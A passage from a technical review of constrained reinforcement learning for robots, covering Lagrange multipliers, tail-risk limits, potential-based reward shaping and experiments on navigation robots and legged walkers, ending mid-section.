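A danger radius wider than the collision radius gives the policy more frequent information. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses both. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within the larger radius of an obstacle, and coming within the smaller one counts as a collision and ends the episode. The policy can therefore learn that it is too close before it hits anything, which also deals with Hao's objection about near misses.

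However, the limit now refers to steps spent near obstacles, and nobody knows in advance how many of those correspond to a 2% crash rate. Roy and colleagues point out that Zhang, Vuong and Ross had to train an unconstrained policy first to find typical costs before they could choose sensible limits. The danger radius also has to be chosen carefully. In the middle of a doorway 0.9 metres wide, a robot's laser is 0.45 metres from either side. With a radius of half a metre, every trip through the doorway counts towards the limit, and a limit of zero would forbid the robot from using the doorway.

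### Limiting the worst episodes

A limit on the average still allows a few terrible trips. Suppose one policy spends 2 steps in the danger zone on every trip, while another spends none on 95% of its trips and 40 on the remaining 5%. Both average 2 steps per trip and meet the same limit, but most people would prefer the first policy.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) tells them apart. It is the average cost of the worst episodes, with a level α that sets how many of them count. At α = 0.9, it averages the worst 10%. He, Huang and colleagues use the standard formula:

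CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / (1 − α) }

C is the total cost of an episode, E is the expected value, and the best u is the cost that a fraction α of episodes stays within. At α = 0.9, the first policy has a CVaR of 2. For the second, the best u is 0, so the CVaR is 2 / 0.1 = 20. This is the average cost of the worst 10% of its trips, half of which spend 40 steps in the danger zone and half none. A CVaR limit of 5 would rule out the second policy and allow the first.

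When the cost of a trip is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, limiting CVaR adds nothing to limiting the crash rate. If 2% of trips crash, the worst 10% of trips contain all the crashes, so the CVaR is 0.2, and limiting CVaR to 0.2 is the same as limiting the crash rate to 2%. A tail limit is useful only when some bad trips are worse than others, such as when cost measures time spent near obstacles.

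Training with a tail limit is more complicated because whether a step matters depends on how much cost the episode has already accumulated. He, Huang and colleagues give the policy an extra input that tracks the remaining cost budget. They also train the cost critic to predict the whole distribution of future costs, since an average would not show the tail.

Their rule for λ is simpler than the formula. It compares the limit with u plus the average cost of recent episodes, because they distrust the critic's estimate for this purpose. That sum is 4 for the steady policy above and 2 for the erratic one, although the erratic policy should have the higher value. The policy update does use the predicted tail, so the method still discourages very bad trips. But λ may not respond to the quantity the designer meant to limit.

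### Tasks that no fixed reward can express

The narrow gap already shows why it can fail to take the penalty weight that training settles on and use it as a fixed penalty from then on. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that involves no danger. A robot moves between a base and two regions it has to monitor. From the base, it must go to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

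Suppose each step at the base earns 1, and steps in the two regions earn λ₁ and λ₂. The possibilities are:

- If both λ₁ and λ₂ are below 1, the robot should be at the base every other step, which leaves too little time for the regions.
- If the larger of them is above 1, the robot should stay in that region forever.
- If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives no guidance.

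Tossing a coin at every step solves the task, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. But no choice of λ₁ and λ₂ makes this policy better than all others.

A robot with memory doesn't need the coin. It could repeat a fixed sequence of six steps: base, first region, first region, base, second region, second region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues supply the memory by making the multipliers an input to the policy. During training, the policy learns how to act under many different multiplier values. In operation, the robot keeps updating the multipliers itself, so the multiplier for a neglected region grows until the robot goes back there. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement, and that a small enough step size brings the reward as close to the optimum as the designer likes. In a test with four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

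For the robot at the gap, this would mean that each crash raises the crash penalty by as much as 49 safe trips lower it. The robot would become more cautious after a crash and less cautious over time. This would keep the average crash rate at the limit, but it may not reassure people who live with the robot.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also gives the policy a running record of how well it has met the constraint, and uses potentials to turn that record into rewards. At each step, the policy earns the potential of the old record minus the potential of the new one. The terms telescope, as in potential-based shaping, but the final potential is deliberately not zero, so that a policy scores worse if it ends far beyond its limit. An earlier method instead gave a reward of minus infinity as soon as the allowance ran out, with the aim of never exceeding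 it in any episode.

The wider dispute is over the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out which preferences can be expressed this way. One condition is *independence*, which requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds.

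The 2% limit breaks this condition. The owner prefers the detour to the gap because the gap's 5% crash rate exceeds the limit. But the owner also prefers a lottery with a 40% chance of the gap and a 60% chance of the detour to the detour alone. If independence held, the owner would prefer the detour alone, because the lottery replaces it with the worse option 40% of the time.

One can take this as an argument against such limits, since it seems odd to call a route too dangerous and then accept some probability of taking it. The limit makes more sense for an owner of a thousand robots who cares about the total number of crashes and doesn't judge any single trip as acceptable or unacceptable by itself. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) confirms that no fixed reward can express a class of tasks that includes constrained ones, but it treats these tasks as a game in which the reward changes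 in response to the policy. The multiplier loop is a game of this kind.

### When a large penalty is enough

The case for constraints is much weaker if the robot must never fail. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty is then enough. Above some threshold, every policy that is optimal under the penalty avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable, and is the best of the policies that do so. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the optimum. In the gap example, penalties of 7 and 700 both send the robot along the detour every time.

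The threshold depends on how early a failure becomes unavoidable. When a robot brakes too late, the crash becomes unavoidable some steps before it happens, and discounting shrinks the penalty over those steps. For a delay of ten steps, the penalty has to be about 11% larger to compensate when γ = 0.99, and 165 times as large when γ = 0.6.

The penalty needed to prevent failure depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to reach a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching the target, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because the satellite could still collect rewards after failure had become unavoidable.

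The proof assumes exactly optimal policies and deterministic movement, and Massiani and colleagues say that it doesn't hold for neural networks. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends it to training that rewards a policy for keeping its actions random, as SAC does. A large enough penalty then brings the policy as close to perfect safety as the designer wants, without reaching it. A very large penalty can still stop an untrained robot from exploring.

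With a limit of zero, the multiplier loop searches for such a penalty. Each crash raises λ and nothing lowers it, so λ climbs until the crashes stop. If people can walk into the robot's path, however, the crashes may never stop completely, and λ then rises without end. For such cases, where their guarantee for penalties no longer holds, Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit above zero.

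## Why keep the reward small once constraints carry safety?

Once a limit covers collisions, a minimal reward keeps only a success term and one progress term. The argument for this design is that a progress term in exact potential form cannot change which policy is best under the limit, while any other dense term can. A collision penalty in the reward would also duplicate the one the multiplier already applies.

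### Shaping under a limit

Suppose the potential Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, so that the shaping rewards telescope to −Φ(s₀). With primes for the values after shaping and E for the average over starting positions, every policy π then satisfies:

J_R′(π) = J_R(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

J_C′(π) = J_C(π)

L′(π, λ) = L(π, λ) − E[Φ(s₀)]

In the first line, every policy's return shifts by the same amount. In the second, the cost does not contain Φ, so the same policies meet the limit as before. The best policy at any given λ therefore stays the same, and so does the λ that training should settle on. The argument also holds if the cost is undiscounted or the limit applies to the worst episodes.

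Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state as a corollary that an optimal policy for the shaped constrained problem is also optimal for the original one. As proof they cite the 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues, as *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) had done for problems without constraints. But that theorem is about the policy with the highest return, which a constraint often rules out. Suppose one policy has a return of 10 but violates the constraint, while two others have returns of 9 and 8 and satisfy it. A reward change that swapped the order of the last two would leave the best policy overall unchanged but change the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Exact shaping can't do this because it preserves the whole ranking of policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification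 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

The corollary therefore holds as long as the potential is zero at the end of an episode. Berducci and Grosu's formula makes no exception for final states, so a designer who copies it has to set the potential to zero there. They also tested the shaping and their safe training method separately, which leaves open how well the two work together.

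### What other dense terms do

Very few other changes to the reward preserve the ranking of policies. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies alike in a known environment only if they differ by no more than potential shaping, a positive factor, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Multiplying the reward by a positive factor also multiplies λ by that factor.

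Partial knowledge of the building gives the designer little extra freedom. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) considers a designer who knows which moves are possible but not how likely each outcome is. If different actions can lead to different next states, exact shaping is still the only addition that preserves the best policies for every task reward. Other terms may well be harmless for a particular task, but the designer has to check that they are.

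With a plain progress reward, taking the narrow gap reduces the time penalty by 1 but causes a crash in 5% of trips, 4 metres from the goal. Success earns 10, the crash limit is 2%, and there is no discounting. The gap stops being worthwhile once a crash reduces the robot's return by 1 / 0.05 = 20 in total. The lost success reward, the lost progress reward and any collision penalty make up part of that 20, and the multiplier supplies the rest.

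| Progress reward | Collision charge | Lost success | Lost progress | λ | Trips through the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| Exact form, any weight | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| Plain, 1 per metre | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Plain, 1 per metre | 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| Plain, 1 per metre | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | None |
| Plain, 3 per metre | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | None |

The exact form leaves λ at 10 because a robot that crashes still receives the full shaping total. With plain progress, a robot that crashes misses the reward for the last 4 metres, so λ settles at 6.

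The first four rows lead to the same behaviour, so the multiplier λ can compensate for a fair number of extra terms in the reward. In the last two rows, a crash already lowers the total reward by more than 20 before λ adds any penalty. The robot then never takes the gap, even though its owner allows two crashes per hundred trips, and λ cannot go below zero to correct this.

Plain progress can also change the best policy while λ is still positive. Without discounting, it equals exact shaping plus a collision penalty that grows with the remaining distance to the goal. Suppose half the training maps contain the gap above, and the other half contain a gap that has the same 5% risk and saves 1.2 units, but where a crash happens 9 metres from the goal. A 2% limit over all maps lets the robot use one of these gaps in 80% of the trips where it comes up.

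With the exact form, using the first gap gains 10 units of return per crash and using the second gains 14, so the reward favours the second. With plain progress at 1 per metre, the gains are 6 and 5, so the reward favours the first. Changing λ can't reverse this, because λ sets the same penalty for a crash in either gap. The robot loses only 0.08 units per trip, but a designer would have trouble finding the cause.

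Reward terms for danger tend to need exceptions as well as weights. Subedi and colleagues penalise their robot for being near obstacles, but exempt obstacles within 1.5 metres of the goal and those within 0.3 metres of the robot, which adds two distances to choose.

### Charging for the same crash twice

When the reward contains only the task and exact shaping, λ measures the task reward that one more permitted crash would bring. In the gap example, raising the limit from 2% to 3% adds 0.1 to the average return, which is 10 per extra crash. In the fourth row of the table, λ is only 2 because the reward already includes a crash penalty that accounts for most of the 10. An engineer reading the log might wrongly conclude that the limit hardly affects performance.

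The designer can discourage collisions from the first batch by starting λ at a higher value instead of the usual near-zero one, which has the same effect as adding a fixed collision penalty to the reward. λ can also fall later if it turns out to be too high. The reward that Berducci and Grosu define for the constrained problem has no collision penalty, and a safety violation just ends the episode. Their model-based training method can use a high, repeated penalty for unsafe states instead of multipliers, but only on trajectories that a learned model predicts.

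A separate cost also makes learning more stable. Roy and colleagues train one critic for the reward and another for each cost, so changing a multiplier doesn't suddenly change the scale of any critic's targets. If the reward includes a collision penalty, the reward critic has to learn about collisions too.

### Costs can be sparse too

A collision cost is sparse, like a success-only reward, because it is zero until the robot hits something. This is rarely a problem early in training, when robots crash often, but once the policy is nearly safe, the cost critic has few crashes to learn from. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses critics that predict too little cost. It adds a memory-driven cost as an early warning, which improved performance within the cost limit on a simulated navigation task with several hazards.

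He, Huang and colleagues use a simpler warning, a danger zone that starts 0.5 metres from an obstacle, 10 centimetres before the collision radius. A robot heading straight for the obstacle at half a metre per second has a fifth of a second before it reaches that radius. Hao suggests combining a multiplier with a cost that depends on clearance, but did not test the combination.

Potential-based shaping can also be applied to the cost. If Φ_C is zero at the start and end of every episode, adding Φ_C(next state) − Φ_C(current state) to an undiscounted cost leaves each policy's total cost unchanged. With Φ_C higher near walls, moving towards a wall would add cost and moving away would subtract it. This could speed up learning, but it wouldn't produce any extra clearance.

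An early warning also has to predict collisions. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, as an early warning. On a difficult simulated driving route, no CLIP score rose before a collision, and the term added to the multiplier had almost no measurable effect. In a different driving simulator, CLIP-based shaping cut catastrophic failures by 12.2 percentage points in the hard setting but increased them in the easy one.

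Some evidence points against keeping safety out of the reward. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) compared several safety signals on two navigation tasks and a running task. An ordinary discounted cost critic gave lower returns and more violations than an estimate of whether the agent could still end up in danger. Training was also more stable with that estimate in the reward than with a Lagrangian penalty on candidate actions. This shows that a separate cost doesn't guarantee better training. It doesn't justify hand-picked weights, because the comparison concerns where the penalty enters one kind of algorithm.

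### The size of the reward still matters

If the designer multiplies every reward in the gap example by ten, the limit stays the same, but λ has to reach 100 instead of 10. With the earlier step size of 70, λ rises by 2.1 per batch while the robot crashes in 5% of trips, so it takes 5 batches to pass 10 and 48 to pass 100. If the designer divides the rewards by ten instead, λ only has to reach 1, and the first update overshoots it. The step size therefore has to be tuned to the size of the reward, which weakens the claim that constraints remove the need for tuning.

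A minimal reward at least makes the scale predictable. At the right λ, no policy has a higher L than the best constrained policy, whose L equals its return J*. A robot that stands still has no return and, if nothing runs into it, no cost, so its L is λd. This gives

λ ≤ J* / d

With a success reward of 1 and a limit of 0.02, λ never needs to exceed 50. The bound is loose, but the designer knows it before training starts, whereas with a dozen step rewards nobody knows J* in advance. Exact shaping doesn't affect the bound, because it shifts the return of both policies equally.

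A multiplier that keeps growing can ruin training. For 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues gave an agent the impossible requirement of never touching the ground, then replaced it with a feasible one. Without normalisation, the multiplier kept growing and the agent's performance collapsed. Normalising the weights prevented this, but it can leave the reward with very little weight when several constraints are unmet. Roy and colleagues therefore added a success constraint, which requires the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes.

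### Where comfort goes

Passengers and bystanders care about jerky steering and sudden braking, but a reward with two terms includes neither. Berducci and Grosu add a comfort term to the potential and multiply it by a score for how close the robot is to its target, so comfort counts for less when the target is far away. The corollary still holds, so the comfort term cannot make the optimal policy any more comfortable. It can only guide learning and perhaps affect which of several equally good policies the robot learns.

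A designer who wants smooth driving has to give up some task reward, through either a constraint or a true reward term. *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) uses both for a robot arm. Collisions and excessive speed are constraint costs of 0 or 1, while two smoothness penalties stay in the reward with weights of 0.001 and 0.0001. This division seems sensible because an owner can name a maximum speed but probably not an acceptable amount of jerk.

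The timing of these terms also matters. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* first trains on the task alone and adds the behaviour terms once progress levels off. Average success rose from 52.4% to 65.8% on its mobile robot, and from 62.1% to 97.6% on four robot-arm tasks with a behaviour weight of only 0.25. The terms had evidently been hindering exploration. The designer still chooses the final weight, although the result depends on it less.

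In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) go further and drop the reward function. They express every objective as a constraint, so the multipliers act as the weights. They use this method to teach a robot with six wheels and telescopic legs to stand up.

### Limits are design decisions

Choosing a limit takes judgement too. Roy and colleagues allow their agent to spend up to 1% of its steps in lava in a small arena, but only 0.1% in a large open world, where they also lower the required success rate from 99% to 80%.

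People outside the training team can discuss a limit on crashes more easily than a collision penalty in the reward. A warehouse owner can say whether two crashes per hundred trips are acceptable and count crashes afterwards to check, but has no basis for choosing between penalties of 6 and 16. A limit on steps in the danger zone mostly lacks this advantage.

### A specification for one robot

This example uses He, Huang and colleagues' simulated robot, a TurtleBot3 with a 180° laser scanner. It navigates a 10 × 10 metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, in episodes of at most 300 steps. The specification below, which is not theirs, assumes a top speed of 5 centimetres per step and a γ of 0.99.

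| Part of the reward | Choice |
|---|---|
| Success | +1 on arrival, which ends the episode |
| Collision | No charge, but the episode ends |
| Time | No charge, because discounting already favours early arrival |
| Progress | 0.99 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) |
| Potential | Φ = 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of steps left on the shortest path; zero after arrival or a crash |
| Timeout | Keep the normal potential and estimate the return after the cut-off |

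The training software computes n from the simulator's map, counting steps inside the danger zone as longer so that the path does not run close to the obstacles. Φ is then roughly the true value of each state for a robot that drives perfectly. At 5 metres from the goal, the best step earns 0, standing still earns −0.0037 and a crash earns −0.37. A potential of minus the distance would have rewarded crashing. A robot that reaches the goal has the same discounted shaping total as one that crashes, so the −0.37 does not act as an extra collision penalty.

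When the reward is small, it barely changes between steps far from the goal. If the policy learns too slowly there, the designer can multiply all rewards and the caps on λ by ten.

| Cost | Counts 1 for | Limit per trip | Cap on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Coming within 0.4 m of an obstacle | 0.02 | 50 |
| Close pass | Each step between 0.4 and 0.5 m | 3 | 0.33 |
| Jerky steering | Each change in turning rate above 0.5 rad/s | 10 | 0.1 |

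All three costs are undiscounted. The close-pass cost excludes crashes, so each crash counts once. The limits of 3 and 10 are starting points, and the designer should revise the limit of 3 after seeing how close passes relate to crashes.

The training log should include a check that the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) in every episode that ends in arrival or a crash. If they don't, the software is using the wrong γ, clipping the reward or giving a final state a non-zero potential. After a timeout, the sum may differ from −Φ(s₀) by at most 0.05. Success, crashes, timeouts and each cost need separate curves because the shaped return mixes several of them.

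The multiplier's curve helps to explain the others:

- If λ reaches its cap while crashes stay above the limit, either no policy can meet the limit or the algorithm isn't finding one. Raising the cap is unlikely to help.
- If λ stays at zero and crashes are well below the limit, the robot has no use for the allowance, or another term in the reward is already deterring it.
- If λ and the crash rate keep swinging, the step size is probably too large.

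The saved policy then needs its own test over enough trips. He, Huang and colleagues test on ten start-goal pairs, but a policy that crashes in 5% of trips would get through ten trips without a crash 60% of the time. Berducci and Grosu accept a new policy only if a 95% upper confidence bound on its cost, from a Student's t-test, stays below a threshold. That test can mislead when crashes are rare. After 100 trips without a crash, the measured variance is zero, so the bound is also zero, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 2% takes 149 trips in a row without a crash.

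## Can constraints replace hand-tuned reward terms in practice?

The specification for the TurtleBot3 has no penalty weights, but the designer still has to choose three limits, three caps and a step size for the multipliers. Most of the evidence on whether this takes less work than tuning penalties comes from video-game characters and walking robots.

### When the limits crowd out the task

None of the 343 agents that Roy and colleagues trained with fixed penalties both met three requirements and performed well. They then used Lagrange multipliers to impose five requirements in the same arena. Besides watching the marker, avoiding lava and keeping its energy up, the agent had to stay on the ground for at least 60% of its steps and below a speed limit for 99%. The reward was again minimal, with only a success term and a progress term.

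With any one limit on its own, SAC agents met the limit and learned to reach the goal within 3 million steps, although the lava limit made the task considerably harder. With all five limits at once, the agents met the limits but never learned to reach the goal. They settled on a trivial behaviour that they could hardly change without breaking a limit.

Part of the reason lies in how Roy and colleagues normalise the multipliers. Training adjusts a parameter z for each constraint, and the weight of constraint k is

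λₖ = e^(zₖ) / (1 + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₅))

if the formula's one constant has its simplest value. The reward receives the weight that is left over. If all five limits stay unmet long enough for each z to reach 3, each constraint has a weight of about 20% and the reward has 1%.

The remedy is the 99% success constraint, which has a weight of 17% if its z also reaches 3. Success alone is a sparse signal, so Roy and colleagues also let the reward borrow that weight whenever it is larger than the reward's own. The progress term then counts for 17% instead of less than 1% until the agent succeeds often enough. They call this a *bootstrap constraint*, and compared four versions over 10 million steps with five random seeds each:

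| Training | Limits | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | None met | Learned very quickly |
| Five limits | Met | Not learned |
| Five limits and a success constraint | Met | Learned |
| The same, with the reward borrowing the success weight | Met | Learned much faster |

The last version also worked with TD3 instead of SAC. A minimal reward was therefore enough for a task with five side conditions, but only when the task itself was also a constraint.

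Roy and colleagues repeated the experiment in a much larger game world with multi-storey buildings, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. The agent learned the task and met four limits (all except the one on speed), though training took up to 50 million steps.

The multipliers needed different settings in the two worlds. The software updated them every 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.03 in the arena, and at every step with a learning rate of 0.00005 in the larger world. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the optimiser moves each z by at most roughly the learning rate per update. Over 2,000 steps, z can move by about 0.03 in the arena and 0.1 in the larger world. Timing still matters, because in preliminary tests, frequent updates from a large sample of older steps made the multipliers overshoot, since many of those steps came from earlier policies.

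One constrained run in the arena used about a hundredth of the training steps of the search over 343 agents, but the two experiments don't match exactly. Each agent in the search trained for only 3 million steps, so some may have needed more training, and Roy and colleagues report no constrained agents with the same three requirements as the search. They measure effort in training runs, which is a reasonable proxy, but they don't count the preliminary runs that helped them choose the multiplier settings.

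### Eleven limits and seven robots

Researchers have gone furthest in replacing hand-tuned reward terms with constraints when training legged robots to walk, a task that differs from navigating to a goal. A walking controller receives a speed and a direction from an operator and earns a reward at every step for matching them. It has no distant goal, so it needs no progress reward. Most of its limits concern its own joints and feet, which the simulator can check at every step, while a navigation robot's collisions are rare and depend on its surroundings. The walking experiments can therefore show how much reward tuning is avoided by using constraints, but they provide little evidence about how often a navigation robot would crash.

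In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, ranging from 11 to 135 kilograms. The reward has three terms, for following the command, using little torque and moving smoothly. Eleven constraints cover everything else, including joint angles, foot slippage, gait and contact between the body and the ground.

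In simulation, all seven controllers met all eleven limits, and Kim and colleagues changed only one reward weight from robot to robot, the one on torque. It ranged from 0.001 to 0.03 even after an automatic correction for the robot's mass, so this one coefficient needed real tuning. (Energy use can become a constraint as well, as it does in *ECO* (2026), a method for training humanoids to walk.)

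Some of the limits also changed from robot to robot. Large quadrupeds had to lift their feet at least 7 centimetres, small ones 5 and Atlas 15. Kim and colleagues chose the range of Atlas's hip joints after watching online videos of it walking. They argue that limits are easier to adjust than weights because they have physical meanings, and the software can read some of them, such as the maximum torque, from the robot's description file.

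They enforce the limits without multipliers. For each constraint, they add log(d − J_C) / t to the objective, where d is the limit, J_C is the policy's cost and t is a constant. The price of one more unit of cost is then

1 / (t × (d − J_C))

At their setting of t = 100, this penalty per unit of cost rises from 0.01 when the policy is 1 unit below the limit to 1 when it is 0.01 units below. An untrained policy starts above its limits, where the logarithm is undefined, so the software temporarily sets each limit to the current cost plus 2% of d. By the formula, the penalty per unit of cost then stays at 1 / (2d) for as long as the policy remains over the original limit, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising.

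The two constants therefore act partly like a penalty weight. Raising t to 1,000, or the 2% constant to 20%, lowers that penalty tenfold. In both cases, vertical and rocking movements of the body averaged about 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. With t at 10, the robot stayed well within every limit but followed commands less well. Still, a single setting worked for all seven robots, so Kim and colleagues only had to find it once.

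As a baseline, they put considerable effort into tuning a reward with twelve terms and no constraints for a quadruped called Raibo. They then used both set-ups to train controllers for Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs, with no changes except the automatic correction for mass. The constrained controller followed commands about as well as on Raibo. The twelve-term controller did much worse and used joint angles far from the intended ones.

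This is a fair test of transfer, but it does not show how well the twelve-term reward would do on Anymal C after retuning, or how long the retuning would take. On Raibo, the twelve-term controller followed commands more closely than the constrained one, with an average error of 0.36 against 0.50. The constrained controller matched it only after Kim and colleagues changed the formula for the command reward and adjusted the weights again.

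They also counted rounds of tuning in a small example, in which a simulated robot slipped, touched the ground with its body and used the wrong gait. They needed nine training runs to fix these problems with penalties (three for body contact, four for slipping and two for gait) and three with constraints (one per problem).

This result comes closer than the others here to measuring engineering effort, but it depends on the starting guesses. The penalty weights started at 1 or 100 and ended at 1,000 or 10,000, so an engineer who started higher would have finished sooner. Kim and colleagues probably also knew from their main experiments which limits would work.

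The controllers worked outdoors on two of the robots. In about 25 minutes of Raibo's sensor logs, its joints were outside the desired range 0.7% of the time, within the limit of 2.5%.

### Making the task a constraint as well

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) enforce limits in *CaT* with a method called Constraints as Terminations. When a simulated robot breaks a limit, the method reduces the current reward and all later ones by a fraction δ, as if the episode had ended with that probability. The robot carries on, so it can learn to recover.

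For each constraint, the software divides the size of the violation by the largest recent one and multiplies the result by a maximum probability p. The largest of these values becomes δ. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the robot applies 3.5, the largest recent excess was 1 and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and ten such steps in a row reduce the later reward to 26% of its value.

Since δ is a fraction, multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the balance between the task and the limits. There is no multiplier to tune. But the rewards must never be negative, or a violation could increase the return by cancelling future losses, and a progress reward is negative whenever the robot moves away from its goal. Adding a constant to every step would fix the sign, but it would reward the robot for not arriving. The designer also can't set a particular violation rate, because p only controls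 how heavily each violation is penalized.

The experiments use Solo-12, a light quadruped robot. Its training involves more than 60 constraint terms but only about ten numerical limits, since many limits apply to each joint or foot separately. Collisions and hard footfalls have a p of 1. For all other constraints, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

On flat ground in simulation, the method earned an average total reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues' reimplementation of N-P3O, an existing constrained algorithm, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When every violation removed all future reward, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. None of the baselines used a reward with hand-tuned penalties, so the experiment didn't measure how much tuning the constraints saved.

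Chane-Sane and colleagues also tried making the task a constraint, which required the robot to stay within 0.2 metres per second of the commanded speed. They tested both versions on the real robot, with 160 attempts each over four obstacles:

| Version | Success | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Speed as a reward, style limits always on | 34.4% | 3.7% |

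Most of the gain came from climbing stairs sideways, where the robot trained with the speed reward often didn't move. With speed as a constraint, the robot more readily broke other limits to keep moving. The last row shows what can happen when a limit applies in the wrong situations. Chane-Sane and colleagues normally switch off the style limits, such as keeping the body level, on uneven ground. A robot that has to stay level can't easily climb a platform as high as its own body.

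Ishihara and colleagues replace the whole reward with constraints to train the six-wheeled robot Tachyon 3 to stand up from a random pose. Twelve constraints require its hip joints to end within 0.001 radians of the target and its telescopic knees within 0.001 metres. The others forbid falling, touching the floor with the body, swinging a leg too fast and ending at a tilt. Any policy that meets all the limits is optimal, so training does not push the policy to do better than the limits require. Ishihara and colleagues concede that the method may not suit tasks such as walking as fast as possible.

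The comparison set the constrained policy against policies trained on five hand-written rewards, each combining a pose term with a penalty of 1 for falling. To keep the comparison fair, the constrained policy used only the pose and falling constraints. It stood up, while none of the five rewards produced a policy that reached the target pose. The best of them rewarded the improvement in the pose at each step, much like a plain progress reward, and the pose itself at the end.

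Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that no reward would work, and they report no search over reward weights, so the baselines received less tuning than a practitioner would usually do. The choice of algorithm also mattered. Lagrangian versions of SAC and a related method, QRSAC, learned the task, but Constraints as Terminations and a Lagrangian version of PPO did not.

The same two methods failed to balance a simulated pendulum when the constraint applied only to the last step. Constraints as Terminations probably failed because it penalizes violations by taking away future reward, and almost none is left at the end of an episode. Arriving at a goal is also a condition on the end of an episode, so a navigation designer who drops the reward could run into the same problem.

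The constraints still competed with one another, as Ishihara and colleagues found when they added them one at a time:

| Constraints | Pose score (1 is perfect) | Body contact | Fastest joint movement | Final roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.925 | 0.5% | 3.0 rad/s | 3.9° |
| Plus body contact | 0.920 | 0.1% | 8.9 rad/s | 6.9° |
| Plus leg swing | 0.901 | 1.0% | 1.1 rad/s | 3.8° |
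| Plus final tilt | 0.896 | 0.6% | 1.7 rad/s | 0.06° |

With the contact constraint, the robot touched the floor less but swung its legs three times as fast. Limiting the swing fixed this but raised contact to twice its original rate. The final policy did not meet the contact limit of zero, and the multipliers for pose, contact and swing kept rising during training. When a policy cannot meet every limit, the final balance depends on how fast each multiplier grows and when training stops, so constraints do not entirely remove the need to choose weights.

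Even so, the policy worked on the real robot without further training. It stood up from all 19 starting poses that Ishihara and colleagues tried.

### Keeping the penalties and adapting them

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, keep penalties in the reward but let the software change their weights during training. Each penalty has a threshold, and the software compares a cautious estimate of the penalty with it:

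Δ = (penalty₁ / threshold₁)² + (penalty₂ / threshold₂)² + …, but at most 1

The main reward has a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share Δ in proportion to their terms in the sum. If the threshold for sideways tilt is 0.2 radians and there are no other penalties, the main reward has a weight of 75% at an estimated tilt of 0.1 radians and 0% at 0.2 radians. The weights respond immediately, whereas a Lagrange multiplier that starts near zero may need many updates before it has much effect.

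Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong used a simulated Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram quadruped rewarded for forward speed and penalized for tilting sideways or lengthwise. They chose the settings for every method through a grid search, so the comparison was fairer to fixed penalties than those in the other robot studies. They also counted violations during training, which matters for a robot that learns on real hardware.

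The well-chosen fixed penalty kept the robot within its limits almost perfectly, with three violations in 25,000 steps. The adaptive method had one in 50,000. A method based on Lagrange multipliers did worse than both, with violations in an estimated 2% of steps. But the fixed penalty made the robot slow, at about 0.3 metres per second, while the adaptive method reached 0.6. (The paper calls this 50% faster, although 0.6 is twice 0.3.)

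A real B1 then learned to walk from scratch in about an hour in each of five trials, without falling. The method did less well on a simulated one-legged hopper. The hopper moved 20% farther and used 57% less torque than with the standard reward, but Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong could not rule out falls. Their theory assumes that the best behaviour has penalties close to zero and that small changes in the policy have small effects, but neither assumption holds for a hopper.

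All the limits in these experiments concern the robot's own body. Tilt builds up gradually, so the weights can shift before the robot falls, but a collision count stays at zero until a collision happens. A navigation robot would need a penalty for low clearance so that the weights can shift before it hits something.

### What the designer still chooses

None of the five methods removes tuning altogether, and none of the studies measures total engineering effort, such as hours of work:

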